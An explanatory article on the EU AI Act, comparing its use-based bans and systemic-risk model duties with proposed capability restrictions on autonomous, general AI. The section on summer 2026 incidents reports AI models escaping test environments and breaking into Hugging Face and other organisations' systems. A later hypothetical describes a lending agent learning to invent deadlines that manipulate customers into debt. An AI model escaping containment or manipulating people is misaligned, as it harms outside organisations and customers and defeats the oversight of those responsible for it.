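# The EU AI Act's bans and systemic-risk rules compared with restrictions on AI capability

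## The AI Act, tool-only proposals and the terms needed to compare them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and mostly regulates AI according to what people use it for. Some researchers and campaigners want a different kind of law, a capability restriction, which would limit AI according to what it can do, regardless of its use. One version, the tool-only rule, would allow AI that serves people as a tool but stop systems that are at once autonomous, general and highly capable.

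Two products show how far apart these approaches are. The first is a modest program, trained on a city's records, that scores residents on their social behaviour so that officials can refuse services to people with low scores. The Act bans it even though it is not powerful. The second is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps with little supervision. It runs on one of the world's most capable models and can keep a company's accounts, write software and negotiate by email for days. The Act allows a company to sell this agent if the firm that provides the model manages the large-scale risks and the agent's particular uses are lawful. A tool-only rule would roughly reverse these results, because it is meant to prevent systems like the agent and the scoring program is too narrow and weak to fall under it. A country could still adopt both kinds of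 law, and a supporter of tool-only rules may well want to ban social scoring too, on other grounds.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Act's rules for AI systems are based on four levels of risk, according to the *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The highest level covers the practices that Article 5 bans outright. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

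The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses, where AI could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The tier also includes AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems are allowed on the market under certain conditions. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, the company behind such a system must manage its risks, keep logs, maintain the quality of its data, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

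The next tier carries transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it as AI-generated. The remaining AI systems, which are the majority, have no tier-specific duties. The Commission estimated their share at 85 per cent when it prepared the law.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. These rules apply to the model itself, even before anyone has decided how to use it. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes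 a threshold.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code they can use to show that they meet these obligations. The AI Office prefers to settle problems through technical talks with the companies. Where talks fail, it can demand information or access to a model, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act therefore allows a very capable model to be taken off the market, but it sets no level of capability at which a model becomes unlawful.

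### When the rules apply

The Act's provisions take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, "the Omnibus"), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed some of the dates. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account.

| Date | What starts to apply |
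|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and the Act's definitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
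| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The Omnibus pushed back both dates for the high-risk rules, by sixteen months for Annex III and by twelve for Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they would need to show compliance. Older guides and some of the European Commission's own answers still give the earlier dates.

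In December 2026, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the bans and the duties for AI models are in force. The newest prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Article 5 lists them as two separate points, but the Commission's overview lists them together as its ninth practice. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

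### What counts as an AI system

All the tiers depend on the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines it as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Omnibus amended other definitions in that article but not this one.

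Autonomy is central to the tool-only proposals, but it plays only a small part in the Act's definition of an AI system. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, explains the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that needs a person to type in its input is still autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody exactly specified. Only systems that run entirely on manual control fail this test, so an email spam filter passes it, as does an agent that works unattended for a week.

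Past that point, more autonomy does not move a system into a stricter tier, and no particular degree of autonomy triggers a ban or a duty by itself. However, the guidelines describe autonomy as an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight. The European Commission also notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as carrying systemic risk.

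The word "infers" narrows the definition more. Under the guidelines, a program that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act. So do ordinary spreadsheets, a dashboard that charts last month's sales, and a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions by a formula its programmers wrote. The Act's ban would not cover the scoring program in the opening example if it only applied a fixed table of points drawn up by officials, even though the result might be just as unfair. To be covered, the program has to infer, for instance by learning from past records how to weigh a resident's behaviour. The exact boundary is less certain, because the guidelines also exclude some long-established statistical methods. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

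The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that bodies certifying high-risk systems use to state which kinds of technology they are competent to assess. The code adds no duty for agents.

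### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. In 2023, for example, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system that ran on it. Under the Act's recitals, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed the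 ban over the personal data used to train ChatGPT's model, and lifted it after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

The Act's bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties apply to systems, while its compute threshold applies to models. A tool-only rule has to deal with both, because much of the autonomy comes from what the developer adds around the model, whereas the breadth of its skills comes largely from training. The same model can answer one question at a time in a chat window, or run for hours with access to a browser, a payment account and a program that keeps prompting it to continue. Anyone drafting a rule that combines autonomy and generality must therefore decide whether to measure the model or the system.

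The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system in its own activity. A software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to draft a wedding speech is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. One company can hold both roles, and a single product can involve several companies. For example, a laboratory might supply the model, a start-up might turn it into an agent, and an insurer might use the agent.

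Most of the Act's duties apply when a provider places a model or system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Providers and deployers can have quite different obligations under the same ban. Under the new bans on sexual imagery, a provider may not place on the market a system that is intended to produce the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks these bans only by using a system to produce that material.

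### The tool-only idea

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, proposes keeping AI that people direct and not building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He expects the unchecked development of autonomous, general systems smarter than people to lead, almost inevitably, to human replacement. The prohibition would last until developers can guarantee that such systems are secure. Aguirre thinks people can have the benefits of AI without the dangerous combination, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who endorses the essay, agrees. If they are both wrong, the rule would do much more harm, because it would hold back medicines and scientific results as well as risks. The rule would also apply at a different stage from the Act. A duty that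 begins with sale leaves a laboratory fairly free before that point, whereas Aguirre objects to building the system at all.

### Five possible triggers

A trigger is the fact about a system that makes a rule apply to it. Five of them matter for this comparison.

The most familiar kind of restriction is on use. The Act bans employers from using software to read staff members' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety purposes, even though the program can be identical in both cases.

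Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute rule could cover only one of two chatbots that give equally good answers, because its developer used ten times as many operations to train it. Such a rule is attractive because a developer can count operations, even before training has finished. Capability is what the finished system can do. A chatbot able to break into a bank's network would meet a capability trigger even if its owner only ever asked it for recipes.

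Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal and act without a person directing the steps. A self-driving car has more autonomy than a navigation app, which only suggests a route to the driver. Generality is the range of tasks that a system does competently. An office assistant that is only decent at translation, tax forms and programming is far more general than a chess program, which may beat every human player but be useless for anything else.

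Real rules mix these. The Act bases its bans and its high-risk tier on use. For models, it starts from generality and then treats compute as a sign of capability. The new bans on sexual imagery come a little closer to a capability trigger, because a system's capabilities are among the features that can make the forbidden output foreseeable. But the European Parliament and Council wrote that the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. They aimed the bans at marketing without safeguards and at abusive use.

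Tool-only proposals apply the full prohibition only to systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. The full prohibition doesn't cover a chess program that is superhuman at chess, because chess is its only task. A self-driving car is also outside it, even though the car acts on its own in traffic and a mistake can kill someone, because driving is nearly all it can do.

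## Checking whether the Act applies: research, internal use and sale

Anyone judging an AI system under the Act first has to ask whether the Act covers it and, if so, whether it applies yet. A laboratory may work on a model for a year before the first customer sees it, and most of the Act's duties depend on later events, such as a sale.

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act). It also covers companies abroad when people in the EU use their system's output. Without this second rule, a bank in Milan could avoid the Act by sending its loan applications to a contractor outside the EU to be scored by AI. The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU,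 list preventing such avoidance as a reason for the rule.

### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 excludes AI systems that companies or governments market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The type of organisation makes no difference, so the Act does not apply to a targeting system that a private contractor runs for an army. It does apply if the police borrow the army's surveillance software to watch a street festival. A company that sells the same product to the army and the police must comply, although the army's own use remains excluded. The exclusion refers only to AI systems, so a company that offers a general-purpose model to everyone still has its duties under the Act even if an army is among its customers.

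The Act does cover public security, but this is hard to separate from national security, as an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, points out. An agency that tracks a suspected extremist online may be protecting both.

The Act also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of Google DeepMind's simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. A commercial chatbot that a chemist uses in her laboratory does not qualify on that basis, because its maker built it for other purposes too.

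A model that an AI company builds to do AI research is a harder case. The Act does not define scientific research, but its recitals contrast it with product-oriented research. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks to the EU's chemicals regulation for the difference. That regulation treats work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific, and scaling up a production process as product development. By analogy, training a model with a hidden objective to see whether auditors can find it would be science, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would not. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous scale, and a method that starts as pure research can end up in a product the next year.

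The exclusion that matters most for advanced AI covers research, testing and development, but only until the system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a firm that tries out its hiring software on real applicants cannot keep the trial outside the Act by calling it development. Developers must also follow other EU law during this work, such as data protection law.

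Free and open-source AI systems are outside the Act too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this includes supplying it through a download, a cloud service, a phone app or a chatbot on a website.

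A model can also reach the EU through somebody else. Suppose a laboratory in Canada supplies a model to a Canadian start-up, which uses it to build an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would normally treat the laboratory as the provider of a model on the EU market. The laboratory can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use in the EU. The start-up then becomes the model's provider.

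Putting an AI system into service also triggers the Act, and this includes a company's first use of the system for its own purposes in the EU. Article 2 mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, and much of the dispute about in-house AI comes from that difference.

A company that intends to sell a model may have duties while it is still building it. It is a separate and much less settled question whether the company has any duties for a model it will never sell.

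### Duties before release, for a model that will be sold

The Commission interprets the systemic-risk duties as starting long before a model is sold. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. From then on, the provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider should estimate the total training compute before the run begins, and if the estimate passes the Act's threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

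The European Commission also counts any further training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that keeps improving a model it already sells cannot treat each new version as a new research project. Similarly, Pistillo notes that companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable.

These early duties seem to conflict with Article 2, which excludes development before sale. One way to reconcile the two is that a company bringing a systemic-risk model to market must have managed its risks during development. A company's duties are less clear if it abandons the model partway through training. These guidelines, like those on AI systems, are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

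### A model that its maker keeps in-house

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A company may also never release a model but still use it to write code, run experiments and help train a successor.

On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover such models. Article 2 applies the model rules to providers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, combines these provisions and concludes that duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting apply only to models on the market. Its author calls this a gap in the law but accepts that there is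 room for interpretation.

Pistillo argues for a broader reading. A company that wants its staff to use a model will build it into a system, and when staff in the EU start to use that system, the company has arguably put it into service. Under recital 97 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 97*), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The model duties would then apply as well. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could have the odd result that the Act covers a company's weaker in-house systems but not its most capable ones.

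Recital 97 also exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, combines the two provisions, limiting the exception to models without systemic risk.

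The 2025 guidelines do not repeat this point in their examples of placing a model on the market. Those examples include a model that a company uses for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or for processes that affect people's rights in the EU. On this view, an insurer that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to settle European customers' claims would have placed the model on the market, even if no customer interacted with it.

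One weakness of the broad reading is that it relies heavily on a recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret EU law but does not let them override the articles. The reading also requires a link to the EU, which is easy to find if a company has engineers in Dublin or Paris who use the model. It is much harder to find if the model and all its users are in California, unless the company brings the model's output into the EU. Even Pistillo leaves the work before internal deployment outside the Act, and it is uncertain how much training and testing that includes.

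Pistillo calls the overall question open. The broad reading seems better for a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use in their daily work, but it is less convincing for a model still in testing.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Several AI tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Google also reported that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

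It is unclear whether the Act applied to the OpenAI breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the breach was a murky area for enforcement, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. The answer depends largely on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, whereas the Huxiu commentary describes models that OpenAI was testing internally and did not intend to release.

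If the model was already on the EU market, its provider's duties would continue during the test, at least under the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle. If OpenAI had never released the model, the exclusion for development work would be a much stronger defence. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

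The rule on real-world testing probably doesn't settle whether the Act applies, even though the models reached real companies' computers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A break-in the developer never planned doesn't fit this definition well. That doesn't make the break-ins lawful, and Huxiu's commentator says a person who did the same would have committed a series of crimes.

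The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers only days after the OpenAI incident, and it acted without waiting for a court ruling. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a news report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She has repeatedly called the Act adequate for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026), but lawyers contest how far it reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

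The requests do not show that the Act covered the tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and the AI Office can question them about those models anyway. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of AI models developed for internal use within Europe, according to Jahangir. Their case is fairly strong if even the Commission's reading leaves it unclear whether the Act covers a model in testing.

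### Regulating sale and regulating development

These doubts arise because most of the Act regulates marketing or use. The bans in Article 5 apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The ban on live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places applies only to use. A programmer who builds a social-scoring system and leaves it on a hard drive has not broken the ban on social scoring. The systemic-risk duties apply during training too, but they mainly require a company to manage the risks of what it is building.

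A capability restriction like the one Aguirre proposes would apply to building a system, because a system can escape human control from inside a laboratory. The summer's break-ins were a modest example of how a test can harm outsiders with no customer involved. In a related criticism, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system or model has clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that this assumption becomes unreliable when agents act and adapt on their own.

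Some American states partly regulate development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most advanced models, as Pistillo notes. Development can trigger an Illinois law, according to the Huxiu commentary, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment. Requiring developers to manage and disclose risks is also much less restrictive than a ban.

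A ban on building would be harder to enforce than a rule about sales, because product launches are public while training takes place in private data centres. The regulator would have to find out about a project early and predict what the finished system could do, or else let the company build it and then order its destruction. The ban would also restrict research that the EU's legislators chose to exclude from the Act, partly out of respect for the freedom of science (recital 25). A university group that trained a powerful autonomous agent solely to study it could fall outside the Act altogether, yet break a ban on building such systems as soon as the agent worked.

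## Checking whether a practice is banned under Article 5

Once the Act applies to a system, the next step is to compare the system with the bans in Article 5. Each ban has several conditions, and a practice is unlawful only if it meets all of them, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Some conditions are vague. For example, the Act does not define "significant harm", so companies and regulators rely on the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, about 140 pages of explanations and examples from February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but Kiefer writes in *AI Act in practice* that supervisory authorities will use them to interpret and enforce the bans.

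### Harmful manipulation

The ban on harmful manipulation has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
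4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines take the meaning of "material distortion" from EU consumer law, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended harm, because the effect on behaviour is enough (recital 29).

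One of the guidelines' examples of a banned system is a chatbot that impersonates a person's friend or relative to defraud them. The false identity is the deceptive technique. If a man sends his savings to a voice he believes is his daughter's, he has made a decision he would not otherwise have made and suffered a serious financial loss.

A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, which applies only where there is significant harm. The Commission considers the discomfort of quitting temporary and outweighed by the benefit to health. Lawful persuasion is also outside the ban. DLA Piper summarises it as presenting arguments in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the system's aims and how it works.

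### Exploiting vulnerability

The next ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if they deceive no one. The exploitation must also materially distort the person's behaviour, or aim to, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* covers an example from the guidelines, a game that studies how each child plays and then hands out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Even if the children know they are playing a game, it takes advantage of their age, and the likely harm is addiction and its effects, such as lost sleep and trouble at school.

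Using a person's age or income in a decision is not exploitation by itself. Under the guidelines, a bank may offer loans using an AI system that takes both into account, as long as the bank follows financial, consumer and data protection law and has designed the system to support vulnerable customers.

The list of vulnerabilities is closed. The guidelines leave out loneliness, for instance, because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position. If a companion chatbot pressured a lonely but healthy and well-off adult into spending thousands of euros, it would therefore be banned only if it fell under the manipulation ban, and a regulator would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique.

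### Social scoring

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* divides the ban on social scoring into three conditions, all of which must be met. First, a company or public body places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Second, the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, including inferred ones. Third, the resulting score leads to at least one of two kinds of unfavourable treatment.

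The social-scoring ban covers two kinds of treatment. The first is unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, such as a city denying a family a nursery place because the parents often return library books late. The second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, even if the context is related, such as the library banning the family for life over a single late book. Neither kind has to cause significant harm, so a breach is easier to prove in that respect than a breach of the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

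The ban on social scoring also covers private companies. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines treat it as unacceptable social scoring when an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance. Financial credit scoring and targeted advertising can be legitimate if they comply with EU and national law. A lender that checks unpaid debts is using information about borrowing to decide whether to lend, whereas the insurer is using information from one part of a customer's life to make a decision about another.

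### The biometric and policing bans

The five remaining original bans are more specific, and much depends on single words in them.

**Crime prediction.** The Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A tool that predicts which streets will have burglaries is generally outside the ban, because it assesses places. Under the guidelines, the ban applies to private companies in some situations, such as when they make these assessments on behalf of the police.

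**Scraping faces.** Article 5 bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Searching online for pictures of one missing child is targeted, so it is allowed. The guidelines also exclude from the ban collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because the model does not recognise anyone. Data protection law may still forbid the collection.

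**Emotion recognition.** The ban covers workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety uses. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a program that judges the mood of a written email is outside it. A program that detects a pilot's tiredness is also outside the ban, because recital 18 classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions.

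**Sensitive traits.** The Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or philosophy, politics, sexual orientation or sex life, or by whether they belong to a trade union. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can label a set of training photographs to check that it represents different groups fairly.

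**Live identification by police.** The last of the original bans covers "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, such as cameras that compare the faces in a crowd with a watchlist. It allows three purposes, each only where strictly necessary:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
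- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions apply only if a country has passed a law permitting this kind of use, so the ban is absolute elsewhere. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based only on the system's match. The Act treats searching recorded footage afterwards as a high-risk use with its own rules,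 not as live identification.

### The new bans on sexual images and child abuse material

Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They come from the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

One ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, nudes of people who do not exist, or shopping apps that show a customer in a new swimsuit without exposing intimate parts. Simply brightening an existing nude photograph does not break the ban either, because the edit does not expose more of the person.

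The other ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It exempts activities that national law recognises as legitimate, including criminal investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

The check for a provider is the same under both bans. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is unlawful because the forbidden output is its intended purpose. For an image generator sold to advertising agencies, a regulator would ask whether users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden material with it without significant technical modification. If they can, the product is unlawful unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct any observed or reported misuse.

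The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so one failure is not automatically a breach. The standard will rise as safeguards improve, so a provider that stops updating its filters could fall below it.

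The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the prohibition covers general-purpose generative AI as well as purpose-built apps. Euronews (2026) reported that the provisional deal negotiators reached in May would make developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to create non-consensual nude images. The adopted text is narrower, because a provider with adequate safeguards is not responsible for every user who gets around them.

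This changes how Article 5 works. The guidelines had already said that providers should not release systems reasonably likely to be used for banned purposes, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), but guidelines are not binding. Providers also passed the bans on to their customers. For example, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells users not to use its services for the banned practices. For sexual images, such a clause would hardly be enough on its own, since the law now requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output.

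The new bans therefore come closer than the others to regulating what a system can produce, but a provider may still sell a system that is able to make such images, as long as ordinary users cannot readily access that ability. Under a rule like the one Aguirre proposes, developers could not use filters instead of leaving the capability out, at least until they could guarantee security.

### How member states argued over the new bans

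The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus was about delays and simplification and included neither ban. The Council and the Parliament both added a prohibition in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

In between, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, caused a scandal by generating thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Spain then proposed a new ban to the other member states.

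Their written responses are in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Finland objected that adding prohibited practices would complicate the negotiations and delay the Omnibus until close to the start of August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. It argued that companies needed more notice. Belgium supported the aim but also did not want to delay the Omnibus. Ireland was in favour but warned that careless drafting could have unintended effects. Slovenia also backed Spain but worried about duplicating EU laws that already dealt with such material.

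Finland was nearly right about the timing, since the Omnibus entered into force only six days before the old deadline. Slovenia's objection is weaker. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mainly deal with how the images spread. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* makes a similar point. The Digital Services Act can apply to Grok because Grok is part of a large platform, but it may not cover a stand-alone nudification app.

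The final text describes the conditions in more detail than either the Council's or the Parliament's position, which partly answers Ireland's concern. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it does not measure support for the bans alone.

### Intelligence, autonomy and generality play no part

As worded, Article 5's bans depend on the technique a system uses, its purpose, where it is used, or the harm that follows, not on how intelligent, autonomous or general the system is. The new bans mention "capabilities" only as one sign that the forbidden output is foreseeable.

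A crude system can therefore be illegal while a far more advanced one is lawful. The Act bans a nudification app even if it runs on a small image model that is several years old and can do nothing else. It allows the most capable image generator on the market, which can produce almost any picture a customer describes, if the generator's safeguards are good enough. A much more capable version would also be lawful as long as its safeguards still worked.

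The bans apply to AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the bans on manipulation and exploitation as particularly relevant, and adds that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.

Suppose a lender gives an agent the goal of selling as many loans as possible. After thousands of conversations, the agent finds that customers sign more quickly if it invents a deadline. Some take on debts they cannot repay. Nobody told the agent to lie, but the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and the guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without its maker intending it. The company could still argue that the agent's techniques were not "purposefully" manipulative. It could also argue that the customers would have borrowed anyway, and a regulator would need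 the agent's records to show otherwise.

More autonomy makes this kind of breach more likely, because the agent chooses its own methods and nobody checks each message, but it does not make the legal test stricter. Article 5 barely covers the risks that most worry supporters of tool-only rules. An agent that breaks into a company's network or copies itself to another server does not violate Article 5 unless it does so by manipulating people in a way that meets all four conditions. Other parts of the Act and criminal law may still apply.

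### Fines and enforcement so far

A breach of Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The maximum is the higher of these figures for a large company and, under Article 99, the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000 under the Act, although its owners could also face criminal charges.

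National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including small apps that run on another company's model. Anyone can complain to the competent authority, and the Commission says people can also enforce the bans directly in court.

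Authorities have been able to issue fines under Article 5 since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one by early December 2026. After the Grok scandal, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. On 2 December, it used the same law to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading.

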